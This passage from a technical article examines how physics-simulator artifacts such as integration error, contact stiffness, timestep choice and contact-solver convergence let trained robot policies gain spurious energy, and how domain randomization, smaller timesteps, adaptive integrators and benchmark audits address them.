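A body with restitution $e$ dropped from height $H$ rebounds to $e^2 H$. With $e = 0.5$, the top of *LocoWM*'s range, a 20-centimeter drop gives a 5-centimeter rebound. Nie and colleagues draw $e$ between 0 and 0.05, so the same drop gives a rebound of at most half a millimeter, and their policy is trained with almost no variation in bounce. *CTBC* and *BeamDojo* use the full range from 0 to 1. *CTBC*, whose robot climbs steps without seeing them, uses wide friction and restitution ranges specifically to compensate for simplified contact physics.

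Randomizing restitution discourages a gait that depends on one particular bounce. It does little about the force an engine applies to separate overlapping bodies, because that force depends on the depth of the overlap and can act on bodies that were barely moving. The can that PhysX threw out of its basket reached about 110 times its earlier speed, whereas bodies never separate faster than they approached through restitution alone.

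### Mass and inertia

Mass and inertia change how much a given force accelerates the robot, and mass also changes its weight. Some recipes add a load to the robot's body, up to 12.5 kilograms in *SSR*, and others scale each link's mass. *Whole-Body Dexterity* draws object masses between 0.4 and 1.2 kilograms and scales inertia along with mass, because a heavier object of the same shape should resist rotation more. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which trained a robot hand to turn a block, perturbs each component of gravity with a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s².

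These draws mainly address parameter error, but they can also change numerical error. Iterative contact solvers tend to converge slowly when a heavy body rests on a light one, so a new mass ratio changes how much error remains after a fixed number of iterations. This effect is unplanned because nobody chooses mass ranges with the solver in mind, and an artifact may persist across the whole range.

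A multiplicative range also fails when the nominal value is zero. The fall-recovery recipe scales *armature*, the inertia of the motors' rotors, by 0.5 to 1.6. That range would change nothing if applied to Isaac Gym's default of zero. The user has to enter a realistic value first or use an additive range.

### Joint damping and motor gains

Most of these policies output target joint angles, and a simple controller turns each target $q^{*}$ into a torque:

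$$\tau = K_p (q^{*} - q) - K_d \dot{q}.$$

The position gain $K_p$ acts like a spring pulling the joint toward its target, and the derivative gain $K_d$ resists motion. Passive joint damping adds another term proportional to $-\dot{q}$. Randomizing these values makes the same action produce different motion, which accounts for uncertainty about the real motors.

It also affects artifacts that depend on fast movement. Damping removes energy in proportion to the square of joint speed, so a rapid twitch that gains energy from the integrator may lose that gain in episodes with heavy damping. The opposite can happen as well. If the engine computes the damping torque from the velocity at the start of an update of length $h$, the velocity of a joint with inertia $I$ becomes

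$$\dot{q}_{\text{new}} = \left(1 - \frac{h K_d}{I}\right)\dot{q}.$$

When $hK_d/I$ exceeds 2, the joint speeds up at every update, and the damping adds energy. With a timestep of 5 milliseconds and $K_d = 1$ N·m·s/rad, this happens for inertias below 0.0025 kg m². Tripling $K_d$, as the top of *GOTT*'s range does, would raise that threshold to 0.0075 kg m², so a joint with an inertia of 0.005 kg m² that is stable at the nominal gain would become unstable. Implicit actuator models avoid this failure by solving for the velocity at the end of the update.

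The usual list of randomized parameters omits some joint effects, such as static friction, the torque a joint must overcome before it moves. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added static friction. With values based on measurement, training became difficult and the real robot jittered badly. A much wider range worked, which the paper attributes to some episodes having almost no static friction, making learning easier.

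### Contact stiffness and damping

"Stiffness" in a randomization table almost always means the motor gain $K_p$. Contact stiffness describes how strongly two touching bodies resist overlapping. In the simplest model, a contact behaves like a spring and a damper:

$$f_n = k\delta + b\dot{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the depth of overlap, $k$ the stiffness and $b$ the damping. The force is zero when the bodies are apart.

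Stiffness directly sets how far a robot sinks into the floor. A 50-kilogram robot standing on a contact with $k$ = 50,000 N/m sinks about one centimeter, and at 200,000 N/m it sinks a quarter as far. Stiffness also changes the rebound. For a body of mass $m$ hitting this spring, the ratio of exit speed to entry speed is approximately

$$e \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\pi\zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right), \qquad \zeta = \frac{b}{2\sqrt{km}} < 1.$$

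Quadrupling the contact stiffness $k$ while keeping the damping $b$ the same halves the damping ratio $\zeta$. If $\zeta$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the body leaves the floor at 53 percent of its entry speed instead of 25 percent. A policy that times its push-off to the springiness of one simulated floor would mistime it when $k$ changes. Contact stiffness is one of the few physical parameters that directly disturb artifacts in which a body sinks into the floor and is pushed back out.

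It can also create them. Suppose a foot with an effective mass of one kilogram meets an undamped spring, and the engine uses semi-implicit Euler, a common integrator that updates velocity first and position second. The simulation is stable only if

$$k < \frac{4m}{h^2},$$

which is 160,000 N/m at a timestep of 5 milliseconds. A range from 50,000 to 200,000 N/m would cross this limit, and the stiffest floors would feed energy to the foot. Engines that solve contacts as constraints have different limits. MuJoCo expresses softness as a time constant, with stiffness proportional to one over its square, and by default keeps that constant at no less than twice the timestep.

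The twelve recipes may omit contact stiffness because simulators limit access to it. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies* notes that simulators often do not allow changes to contact softness during training. Genesis lists methods for setting friction, mass, center of mass, motor gains and armature separately in each simulated copy, but none for contact stiffness. NVIDIA's older list is longer and includes restitution, but it also lacks contact stiffness.

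The humanoid paper also tested policies on ground softer than any in their training. The team trained the policies in Isaac Gym and ran them in MuJoCo with a contact time constant of 0.1 seconds. MuJoCo's default is 0.02 seconds, so the contact spring was 25 times weaker than usual. The test also added rough terrain and changed the robot's feet. All three policies trained with ordinary randomization fell within six seconds.

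Three others, trained with extra joint torques from a small neural network, walked for the full minute. The network took the robot's state as input, and the team redrew its weights at random each episode. The falls show that varying friction, mass and damping had not prepared those policies for a different kind of contact. But the test changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of softness, and a fall on soft ground doesn't prove that a policy had exploited hard ground.

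### Timestep

Several papers randomize something they call timing or a timestep, but most of them do not randomize the physics timestep. *SwingBot* lists action and observation delays under "timing". *Flow Policy Gradients* delays motor commands by up to two physics updates, each fixed at 5 milliseconds. Such delays change when the policy receives observations or when its actions take effect, but not how the engine integrates motion.

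Peng and colleagues varied the time between actions to imitate the latency of the real controller. Each interval was 40 milliseconds plus a random amount, whose average varied by episode from 1 to 8 milliseconds. They state a physics timestep of 2 milliseconds throughout. They do not explain how the simulator covered the extra time, but nothing in the paper indicates that the physics became coarser or finer. Varying the interval mattered a great deal on the real arm, which is best read as evidence about latency.

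Andrychowicz and colleagues did vary the physics timestep. Each action lasted ten MuJoCo updates, and the length of an update was

$$h = 8\ \text{ms} + \text{Exp}(\lambda),$$

where $\text{Exp}(\lambda)$ is a random delay with mean $1/\lambda$. They drew $\lambda$ once per episode between 1,250 and 10,000 per second, so the average addition was between 0.1 and 0.8 milliseconds. Because the number of updates stayed at ten, the control interval grew too, from 80 milliseconds to an average of 81 to 88.

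This timestep randomization changes integration error only slightly, and it never makes the timestep smaller than its nominal value. Under plain Euler integration, the method that gave Sims's swimmers free energy, the energy of a limb vibrating three times a second multiplies by about 17 every second at a timestep of 8 milliseconds. The factor is 22 at 8.8 milliseconds and 1.4 at 1 millisecond. MuJoCo's integrators behave better, but an exploit that works at 8 milliseconds will probably still work at 8.8. To make it fail in some episodes, the range has to include timesteps small enough that the error nearly vanishes, and those episodes take more computation.

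Hardware also limits how the timestep can be randomized. Andrychowicz and colleagues generated experience on 384 machines with 16 processor cores each, which ran many separate simulations, so the timestep could differ between them. Many recent training methods instead simulate thousands of robots together on a graphics processor. If all the robots share a timestep, it can vary during training but not between robots. Neither Genesis nor NVIDIA lists the timestep among the properties that users can randomize.

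### Why a bug in the collision code survives

Randomizing mass or friction cannot repair collision code, as the basket fault shows. The engine computes the distance between two bodies from their shapes and positions alone, so the false overlap between the can and the basket wall is the same whatever mass or friction is drawn. The solver then computes an impulse that separates the bodies fast enough. A can ten times heavier receives an impulse about ten times larger and leaves at roughly the same speed, which is consistent with the nearly unchanged ejection rate in the stress test.

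*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies* states that randomizing parameters has the same effect as adding a torque to each joint of the unrandomized simulator. The engine's equations fix the form of that torque, so training covers only the behaviors those equations can produce, however wide the parameter ranges are.

Geometry is an exception because the distance calculation uses shape. *GOTT* scales its objects by 0.96 to 1.04. Scaling the basket that much would change its triangles' edge lengths by at most 4 percent, so only triangles already close to PhysX's size limit would cross it. NVIDIA's list also includes two offsets, one for how near two surfaces must be before the engine generates a contact and one for the separation at which they come to rest. None of the twelve recipes lists these offsets, and shifting a surface by a millimeter would not hide a false overlap of two centimeters.

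## Smaller timesteps and what they remove

Randomizing the timestep over a narrow range leaves most of the integration error in place. A smaller timestep reduces that error in every episode. For a simple spring, a few lines of algebra give the size of the reduction.

### The energy that Euler's method creates

Consider a mass on a frictionless spring, whose true energy never changes. Let $x$ be its displacement, $v$ its velocity and $\omega$ its natural frequency in radians per second, so that its acceleration is $-\omega^2 x$. Explicit Euler, the method behind the free energy of Sims's swimmers, computes both updates from the old state:

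$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n.$$

The energy per unit of mass is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$. When the updates are substituted into it, the cross terms cancel:

$$E_{n+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(v_n - h\omega^2 x_n)^2 + \omega^2 (x_n + h v_n)^2\right] = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)\,E_n.$$

Every update multiplies the energy by the same factor, wherever the mass is in its cycle. A time $T$ contains $T/h$ updates, so the energy grows by a factor of about $e^{\omega^2 h T}$. Halving the timestep halves the exponent, and doubling the frequency quadruples it. Fast movements therefore gain far more energy than slow ones.

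Semi-implicit Euler changes one term, using the new velocity to update the position. For the spring, this keeps $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2 - h\omega^2 x v$ exactly constant. The true energy differs slightly from that quantity, so it rises and falls within each cycle but has no long-term drift. This holds for $h < 2/\omega$, the same stability limit as for the contact spring in the previous section.

Implicit Euler evaluates the acceleration at the end of the update instead of the beginning. Its error has the opposite sign, with $E_{n+1} = E_n / (1 + \omega^2 h^2)$.

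For $\omega = 20$ rad/s, or about three oscillations a second, the energy after one simulated second is the following multiple of its starting value:

| Timestep | Explicit Euler | Semi-implicit Euler | Implicit Euler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 50 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 0.02 |
| 1 ms | 1.49 | 0.98 to 1.02 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 ms | 1.04 | 0.998 to 1.002 | 0.96 |

Implicit Euler adds no energy in this example, but it removes some, which is also a numerical artifact. A policy could learn to rely on this damping to steady a leg, which would then wobble on a real robot.

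### Choosing an integrator

A better integrator can remove more error than a smaller timestep. MuJoCo does not offer explicit Euler because its developers consider the semi-implicit version strictly better. The *Numerical Methods Primer* in the documentation of DART, another robotics engine, also describes a semi-implicit scheme. The swimmers' exploit therefore does not work in its original form in either engine.

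But robots are more complicated than a single spring, and no integrator is best for all of them. In one example from MuJoCo's documentation, an ellipsoid rolling down a slope quickly diverges under the engine's `Euler` option, a semi-implicit method, because the forces from its spin depend on velocity. The recommended option, `implicitfast`, handles it well. In another example, a complicated pendulum diverges under both options and loses energy under a more fully implicit one. Fourth-order Runge-Kutta, which evaluates the accelerations four times per update, conserves the pendulum's energy well.

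For systems that conserve energy, the developers found Runge-Kutta more stable and more accurate than the simpler methods, even when those used a quarter of the timestep and so took the same amount of computation. With strong damping or other large velocity-dependent forces, an implicit method can be much more stable than Runge-Kutta.

In September 2026 MuJoCo gained an integrator called `discrete`, which also treats springs and position-controlled motors implicitly. It remains stable at timesteps far above $2/\omega$ but adds some damping. This stability prevents the most visible symptom of a timestep that is too long, which is the simulation blowing up. The remaining error, such as extra damping of a robot's motion, is harder to notice and so may not get fixed.

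### Contact within one timestep

An engine that checks for overlap only once per update can miss the moment of impact. With a timestep of $h$, a body approaching at speed $v$ can be up to $vh$ deep when the engine first registers the contact. At 2 meters per second, that is 10 centimeters with a 50-millisecond timestep, 1 centimeter with 5 milliseconds and 2 millimeters with 1 millisecond. Some engines reduce this depth without a smaller timestep. According to the *Integration parameters* page of its documentation, Rapier, a general-purpose engine, creates contacts shortly before two bodies touch so that the solver can stop them at the surface.

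Detecting contact late can create energy even under semi-implicit Euler at a stable timestep. For example, suppose a foot with an effective mass of 1 kilogram lands at 1 meter per second on an undamped contact spring of 50,000 N/m. With a timestep of 5 milliseconds, the foot may be anywhere from 0 to 5 millimeters deep when the spring first acts. At 5 millimeters, it leaves the ground with 41 percent more energy than it had on arrival, and at 2.5 millimeters, it leaves with 16 percent less.

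The gain arises because the foot sank in without resistance, and the spring then pushes it back from the full depth. For any undamped contact spring with $\omega = \sqrt{k/m}$ and $\omega h < 2$, the energy after the bounce is bounded by

$$1 - \frac{(\omega h)^2}{4} \;\leq\; \frac{E_{\text{out}}}{E_{\text{in}}} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{1 - (\omega h)^2/4}.$$

With a 1-millisecond timestep, the foot's energy can change by at most 1.3 percent. At 5 milliseconds, a policy that can adjust its landing by a millimeter or two could learn to favor the depths at which the foot gains energy. Contact damping would reduce this gain.

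Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, observed a similar sensitivity in MJX, a version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors. They threw simple shapes onto a plane with stiff contact at different initial velocities. At the default timestep of 2 milliseconds, the distance the shapes traveled oscillated rapidly as the velocity increased, which they traced to the discrete timestep. An optimizer searching over throws would settle on one of the spurious peaks.

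Soft contacts have their own minimum number of updates. A MuJoCo contact acts like a damped spring with a time constant $T_c$. At the default damping, and ignoring a small scaling factor, the acceleration that it aims for is

$$a = -\frac{2}{T_c}\,v - \frac{1}{T_c^2}\,r,$$

where $r$ is the distance between the surfaces, negative when they overlap, and $v$ is its rate of change. If the engine evaluates this at the start of an update, the damping term multiplies the velocity by $1 - 2h/T_c$. When $T_c = 2h$, damping alone stops the body in a single update. With a shorter time constant it reverses the motion, and below about $1.2h$ the oscillation grows from one update to the next.

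MuJoCo's *Modeling* chapter explains that the engine keeps the time constant at two timesteps or more to prevent this kind of instability, though users can switch this safeguard off. Two timesteps are enough for stability, but resolving the shape of an impact takes more. The default time constant of 20 milliseconds spans ten timesteps of 2 milliseconds but only four of 5 milliseconds.

The safeguard complicates comparisons between timesteps. If a user requests a time constant of 5 milliseconds with a timestep of 5 milliseconds, the engine uses a time constant of 10 milliseconds instead, which makes the contact four times softer than requested. Halving the timestep restores the requested value, so the contact becomes four times stiffer and the integration becomes finer at once. Either change could alter how a policy performs.

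Some sinking comes from how soft the simulator makes the ground, not from numerical error. Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, dropped a model of Spot, a four-legged robot, onto the ground in several simulators with a timestep of 1 millisecond. It sank up to 31 millimeters in MuJoCo and 6.4 millimeters in their own simulator. They had left MuJoCo's contact parameters at their defaults, so most of the difference probably comes from how soft the ground is in each simulator. If so, a smaller timestep would hardly change it.

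### Aborting simulations that break the solver

A simulation can fail outright when a movement is too violent for the chosen timestep. Taylor and Massey describe this problem in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. They ran into it in 1999 and 2000, when they rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs with MathEngine, a commercial engine. They generally used a timestep of 50 milliseconds, at which semi-implicit Euler would be unstable for any spring that oscillates more than about six times a second.

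Taylor and Massey tried to limit joint forces, but creatures still evolved movements the engine could not resolve. The contact solver failed to converge, the integrator then produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew apart in random directions.

The engine issued warnings when such a failure was close. Taylor and Massey counted each creature's warnings and aborted its evaluation once the count passed a threshold. They also checked for very high velocities and aborted the evaluation of any creature that had already broken apart. From their experience with several engines, they expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need similar checks.

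Aborting keeps creatures that exploit the worst failures from being selected, but it does not make the physics more accurate. A creature that gains a little energy at every step without triggering many warnings keeps its advantage, and selection may favor creatures that stay just under the threshold. A smaller timestep would have reduced these small errors too. Taylor and Massey describe the timestep as a compromise, since a typical run already took four to eight hours.

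### Timesteps that adapt to the error

A simulator can save computing by taking long steps during slow motion and short steps during impacts, but it needs a sound rule for choosing the step length. Lehman and colleagues explain that Cheney's soft robots exploited a simulator that estimated a body's stability from its number of cells, so evolution could lengthen the timestep by removing cells.

The number of cells is a poor guide to the error. *Mechanical Models II*, from the documentation of another simulator, ArtiSynth, says that the timestep for connected deformable elements should not exceed the time a disturbance takes to cross the smallest element. That time depends on the size, stiffness and damping of the elements, and removing some of them would not relax the limit. This criterion concerns vibrations inside the body, but Cheney's robots gained their energy by sinking into the ground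 between updates, which depends on how fast they approach it.

*Error-controlled integration* estimates the error itself. Kurtz and Castro's integrator, CENIC, computes each update twice, once as a single step of length $h$ and once as two steps of length $h/2$. If $e$ is the difference between the resulting positions and $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy the user requested, the next timestep is approximately

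$$h_{\text{new}} = h\sqrt{\varepsilon / e}.$$

When $e$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the integrator discards the result and tries again with the shorter timestep. If $e$ is four times $\varepsilon$, it halves the timestep. A robot that moves violently enough to cause large errors therefore also shortens the timestep, which removes the incentive that Cheney's robots followed.

Kurtz and Castro tested CENIC on a difficult manipulation task. A person remotely operated a real two-armed robot to drop thin objects into a plastic bin and then tip them onto a wire dish rack, and the simulator replayed the recorded arm motions. With fixed timesteps of 20, 10 and 2 milliseconds, the simulation showed artifacts such as objects rattling or passing through the bin and the rack. At 1 millisecond, the visible artifacts disappeared, but the simulation ran at about a fifth of real time. With error control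 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$, the artifacts also disappeared, and the simulation ran more than three times faster than real time.

Error control still leaves errors that an optimizer can exploit. If a thin object lies between two positions that the integrator computes, the full step and the two half steps may both skip over it and give matching results. Kurtz and Castro do not guarantee that thin objects will stay apart, and they recommend an accuracy slightly finer than the smallest feature in the scene.

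The integrator also measures error in position only, because velocities jump at every impact and measuring their error would force very short timesteps. Kurtz and Castro chose the version that conserves energy less accurately, because the alternative was 5 to 20 times slower on a test with many hard contacts. They argue that robotics rarely needs strict energy conservation. That is reasonable for replaying a recorded motion, but less so for training, where a policy may find and repeat motions that gain energy.

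Paulus and colleagues added adaptive timesteps to MJX. Their integrator compares two methods of different accuracy instead of a full step and two half steps. In a test with a bouncing cube, this reduced the error by several orders of magnitude for the same amount of computing. Each simulated copy has its own timestep, so an impact in one copy does not slow down the others, which matters when thousands train together. But the team developed the method to obtain accurate gradients (the rates at which the outcome changes with the robot's actions) and did not test whether it stops policies from exploiting the simulator.

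### The error that remains at small timesteps

Below some timestep, other errors dominate and reducing it further achieves little. In *Ostrich*, Kučera and Zimmermann (2026) measured this point against a real robot. They drove a 106-kilogram, three-wheeled vehicle over a wooden pallet 14 centimeters high and recorded 14 crossings. They then replayed the wheel commands in Ostrich (their own simulator), MuJoCo, and the Semi-Implicit solver in NVIDIA's Newton engine. They tuned each simulator on four crossings and tested it on the other ten.

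To find the usable timesteps, they repeated four of the test crossings over a range of timesteps. They counted a timestep as usable if the error in the robot's position and heading stayed within twice the smallest error that the same simulator achieved:

| Simulator | Treatment of contact | Longest usable timestep | Error on the ten test crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | hard contact, solved implicitly | 100 ms | 0.21 m, at 50 ms |
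| MuJoCo | soft contact | 2 ms | 0.32 m, at 2 ms |
| Newton Semi-Implicit | stiff springs, integrated explicitly | 0.5 ms | 0.27 m, at 0.25 ms |

The usable timestep differs between engines by a factor of 200, so no single value is small enough for all of them. In MuJoCo, the error rose as the timestep approached the time constant of the tuned contacts. The Semi-Implicit solver became unstable, as explicit integration of a stiff spring does.

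Once the timestep was short enough, all three simulators reached a similar minimum error. Most of the remaining error came from crossings with sharp turns. The real robot turned more effectively on some runs than on others, but in a simulator with a constant friction coefficient, it always turned by the same amount.

The 100-millisecond timestep applies to a heavy vehicle that mostly rolls. Ostrich uses implicit Euler and models impacts without rebound. At that timestep, implicit Euler would remove 80 percent of the energy of a 20 rad/s oscillation in a single update. A hopping robot would need a much shorter timestep.

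A second error that can survive small timesteps is *gliding*, in which a sliding object hovers slightly above the surface at a height proportional to its speed. Kurtz and Castro attribute it to the way many fast engines, including MuJoCo, simplify the friction problem. With soft contacts like MuJoCo's, the gap does not close as the timestep shrinks, which makes it a structural error. MuJoCo's developers view the effect more favorably, since they expect an object that has sunk into a soft surface to rise a little when it begins to slide. On either view, a policy that benefits from the effect will keep benefiting at a smaller timestep.

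A smaller timestep sometimes corrects the motion but not the gradient. Paulus and colleagues simulated a point mass bouncing off a surface. Smaller timesteps made the gradient more accurate when the contact behaved like a stiff spring, but when the collision reversed the velocity directly, the gradient had the wrong sign at every timestep they tried. This error affects methods that train by differentiating through the simulator, but not those that only compare rewards.

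Smaller timesteps can make a structural error worse. Suppose faulty collision code reports a 2-centimeter overlap that does not exist, and the solver removes it within one update. The object must then move at $0.02/h$ meters per second, where $h$ is the timestep in seconds. That is 4 meters per second at a timestep of 5 milliseconds and 20 meters per second at 1 millisecond.

### The refinement test

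To find out whether a trained policy depends on integration error, an engineer can rerun it with smaller timesteps. The policy stays exactly as it was, and so do its starting states and the control interval. For a policy trained with a timestep of 5 milliseconds, the runs would be:

| Run | Physics timestep | Updates per action | Control interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 5 ms | 4 | 20 ms |
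| $h/2$ | 2.5 ms | 8 | 20 ms |
| $h/4$ | 1.25 ms | 16 | 20 ms |

Current training software makes it easy to shorten the physics timestep without changing the control interval. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), one of the four simulated robots has a shorter physics timestep than the others, but all four share the same control interval.

The control interval stays fixed so that only the physics changes. Retraining the policy at a new control rate would be no substitute for keeping the interval fixed, because the learning algorithm can also depend on it. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) shows that Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each possible action, has no counterpart in continuous time, and predicts that it will therefore work badly when the time between actions is very short.

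Some training setups specify delays as a number of physics updates, as *Flow Policy Gradients* does for its motor commands. A delay of two updates lasts 10 milliseconds in the first run and 2.5 in the last, unless the engineer increases the number of updates to match. In MuJoCo, the contact time constant should be at least twice the longest timestep in the test, so that the safeguard never changes it. If the number of solver iterations per update is fixed, a smaller timestep also means more iterations per simulated second, so the test may reduce some of the contact solver's error along with the integration error.

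If the integration error is small and roughly proportional to the timestep, the average reward follows

$$R(h) \approx R_0 + Ch,$$

where $R_0$ is the reward that the same policy would earn with exact integration. The drop from $h/2$ to $h/4$ should then be half the drop from $h$ to $h/2$. Average rewards of 100, 70 and 55 fit this pattern and suggest that the reward would level off near 40. Contact often makes the reward vary less smoothly, so the estimate is rough, and each average needs enough episodes to distinguish a real drop from chance.

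If the reward falls when the timestep is reduced, the policy depends on something that changes with the timestep. The drop doesn't show which artifact is responsible, because a smaller timestep changes every integration error at once. It also doesn't prove that the policy benefited from the error. A policy may have learned to time its footsteps to a slightly wrong bounce, and may stumble when the bounce changes, even if it gained nothing from the original error.

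Training new policies at the smallest timestep, with the same control interval, helps separate these cases. If the new policies reach the old reward of 100, the original policy was probably only tuned to the coarse physics. If several training runs all stop well below 100, numerical error probably supplied part of the original reward. The robot's mechanical energy gives more direct evidence, because on flat ground with no outside pushes it cannot rise by more than the work the motors have done.

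Little published evidence shows how often learned policies fail this test. Kučera and Zimmermann varied the timestep systematically but replayed recorded commands, and Kurtz and Castro replayed recorded motions. An earlier paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Event-Driven Multi-Agent Decision Processes* (2017), did use learned policies, but for decisions among several agents rather than physical motion. It trained five policies at each of several fixed timesteps and tested them in a simulator that jumps from one event to the next. Policies transferred poorly when the timestep was long enough to hide the order of events. The experiment was designed to demonstrate the problem, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

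A policy whose reward stays steady at smaller timesteps may still depend on gliding, a wrong friction value or a fault in the collision code, none of which shrinks with the timestep. The smallest timestep tested may also be too long to remove an exploit that does depend on it. Under explicit Euler, the energy of the 20 rad/s oscillator grows each second by a factor of 50 with a 10-millisecond timestep, 7.3 with 5 milliseconds and 2.7 with 2.5 milliseconds. An exploit that only needs energy to double each second would work in all three runs and fail only at timesteps below about 1.7 milliseconds.

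## More solver iterations, tighter tolerances and limits on contact correction

The contact solver usually stops before it has fully worked out the contact forces, so they remain approximate even with a smaller timestep. Engineers can let the solver run longer or limit how fast it separates overlapping bodies. Running it longer improves the forces only for the contacts that the engine reports, some of which may not exist.

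### What an iterative contact solver computes

Suppose a heavy box of mass $M$ rests on a light box of mass $m$, which rests on the floor. In one timestep $h$, gravity gives both boxes a downward velocity of $gh$. The solver has to find the impulses (forces multiplied by the time they act) that cancel this motion. The correct values are $Mgh$ between the boxes and $(M+m)gh$ at the floor.

The most common method in physics simulators, according to MuJoCo's documentation, is *projected Gauss-Seidel*, which adjusts one contact at a time. It first finds the floor impulse that would stop the light box on its own. Then it finds the impulse between the boxes that stops them from approaching each other. This second impulse pushes the light box down again, so the floor impulse is now too small and the solver makes another pass. If it starts from zero, then after $k$ passes both boxes still sink at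 a speed of

$$gh\left(\frac{M}{M+m}\right)^{k}.$$

This leftover speed is a *residual*, a measure of how far the current answer is from satisfying the contact conditions. It shrinks quickly for equal masses and very slowly when the upper box is much heavier:

| Mass ratio $M/m$ | Speed left after 4 passes | After 10 | After 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 68% | 39% | 5% |
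| 100 | 96% | 91% | 73% |

Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution* describes a *warm start*, in which the solver begins from the result of the previous update. This helps with boxes at rest, whose contact forces hardly change, but a new impact has no earlier result to start from.

Zhou and colleagues saw this kind of problem with a heavy cube in a set of standard contact tests. In PhysX, the cube landed on a light one and overlapped it by up to 32 millimeters, and the light cube shot out at 63 meters per second. No body in that scene could have fallen faster than about 13 meters per second. MuJoCo handled the same scene without error. The slow convergence in the table would explain the overlap, and more iterations might then prevent it, but the team did not report trying this.

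### What each setting controls

Tightening the tolerance changes nothing if the solver always runs out of iterations first. The Newton engine's documentation lists MuJoCo's default tolerance as $10^{-8}$, which is already strict.

Genesis uses a MuJoCo-style solver, which stops if the remaining error is small or if the latest iteration brought very little improvement. Because of the second condition, a solver that is progressing slowly may stop while still far from the answer.

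In MuJoCo, the contact forces are by definition the solution of an optimization problem:

$$f = \arg\min_{\lambda \in \Omega}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^{\top}(A + R)\lambda + \lambda^{\top}(a_u - a_r).$$

The vector $\lambda$ is a candidate set of forces, and $\Omega$ contains the candidates that friction allows and that push bodies apart. $A$ describes how strongly each force accelerates the contacts, and $a_u$ is the acceleration without contact forces. The remaining two terms make the contact soft. The term $a_r$ is the acceleration of the damped spring from the previous section, and $R$ lets the contact yield under load.

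More iterations bring the solver closer to $f$, while changing the softness settings changes $R$ and $a_r$, and therefore $f$ itself. With soft settings, even a fully converged solver still lets a foot sink into the floor.

MuJoCo's default algorithm is Newton's method, which uses second derivatives to improve all the forces together. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* reports that its version converges in a handful of iterations, so raising the iteration limit may change little. MuJoCo can also check convergence by recomputing the forces from the final accelerations with an exact formula. A large difference between these and the solver's forces means that the solver stopped too early.

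By default, PhysX runs four position iterations and one velocity iteration, according to NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics*. The position iterations add a separating velocity wherever bodies overlap, and the engine uses the resulting velocities to move the bodies. The velocity iterations then solve the contacts again without the added velocity, and the bodies start the next timestep with these new velocities. If there are too few velocity iterations, the bodies keep some of the separating velocity.

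PhysX's newer solver, Temporal Gauss-Seidel, turns each position iteration into a short timestep. Raising the iteration count therefore reduces timestep error as well as solver error, so an experiment meant to isolate solver error should use the older solver. NVIDIA suggests rethinking a simulation that seems to need more than 30 iterations.

Engines also differ in how they control the speed at which overlapping bodies separate:

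| Purpose | MuJoCo | PhysX | Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the passes | iteration limit | position and velocity counts | iteration limit |
| Judge convergence | tolerance, forward-inverse check | optional residual report | residual threshold |
| Make contact softer | time constant and damping ratio | optional spring-damper contacts | optional stiffness and damping |
| Control separation speed | time constant | maximum depenetration velocity | error reduction parameter |

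PhysX's *maximum depenetration velocity* directly limits how fast the engine pushes overlapping bodies apart. Bullet's *error reduction parameter* sets the share of an overlap the engine tries to remove in one update. Zhou and colleagues pushed a can 20 millimeters into the floor of a basket and measured how fast it came out. With Bullet's default, the can came out at 1.02 meters per second, close to MuJoCo's 1.05. Raising Bullet's parameter to 0.8 increased the speed to 10.22 meters per second.

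An engineer can check whether a trained policy depends on solver error by rerunning it with two and four times as many iterations, leaving the timestep, control interval and softness unchanged. The score should settle as the iterations increase. As with smaller timesteps, a lower score does not prove that the policy gained from the error.

### Solving the wrong problem accurately

A small residual means that the solver has nearly satisfied the conditions it was given, but those conditions may not match the scene. NVIDIA's *Collision Behavior Guide* warns that the default limit on contacts per frame can be too low for complex scenes simulated on a graphics processor, which may make collisions look wrong. PhysX also groups contacts into patches to compute friction, and it ignores any patches beyond the first 32 between two shapes. Running more iterations doesn't help in these cases because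 the solver cannot compute a force for a contact that the engine has left out.

The error can also be in the starting scene. In LIBERO, a robot-arm benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of the 2,000 stored starting states placed objects inside the floor or table, up to 37.7 millimeters deep. MuJoCo pushed the objects out at up to 1.83 meters per second. This had almost no effect on scores because the objects came to rest before the policy acted. A more accurate solver would have pushed them out too, since the overlap was part of the scene.

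The cans that PhysX threw out of their baskets are a more harmful example, because the engine reported an overlap that was not there.

### Tracing the thrown cans

Zhou and colleagues found the cause with SimuGuard, a tool they built to audit robot benchmarks. It records the motor commands, object positions and contacts at every physics timestep, and flags any object that suddenly speeds up at a contact unless gravity or a push from the robot could explain the motion. Five robotics engineers reviewed 40 of the flagged events from the can task and judged 37 of them physically implausible. On two other benchmarks, fewer than a third of the flags were real artifacts, so a person still has to check the tool's results.

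SimuGuard then replays the episode. Once bodies touch, PhysX cannot restore a saved state exactly, so the tool rebuilds the scene from its random seed and applies the recorded commands from the first timestep. This replay matches the original bit for bit. In a second replay, the tool changes one setting 0.1 seconds before the first artifact. The two replays are identical up to that moment, so any later difference comes from the change.

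The late switch matters because contact amplifies small differences. When the team applied changes from the first timestep, some failures that involved no artifact also became successes, so the team could not tell from the replays which setting had fixed the problem.

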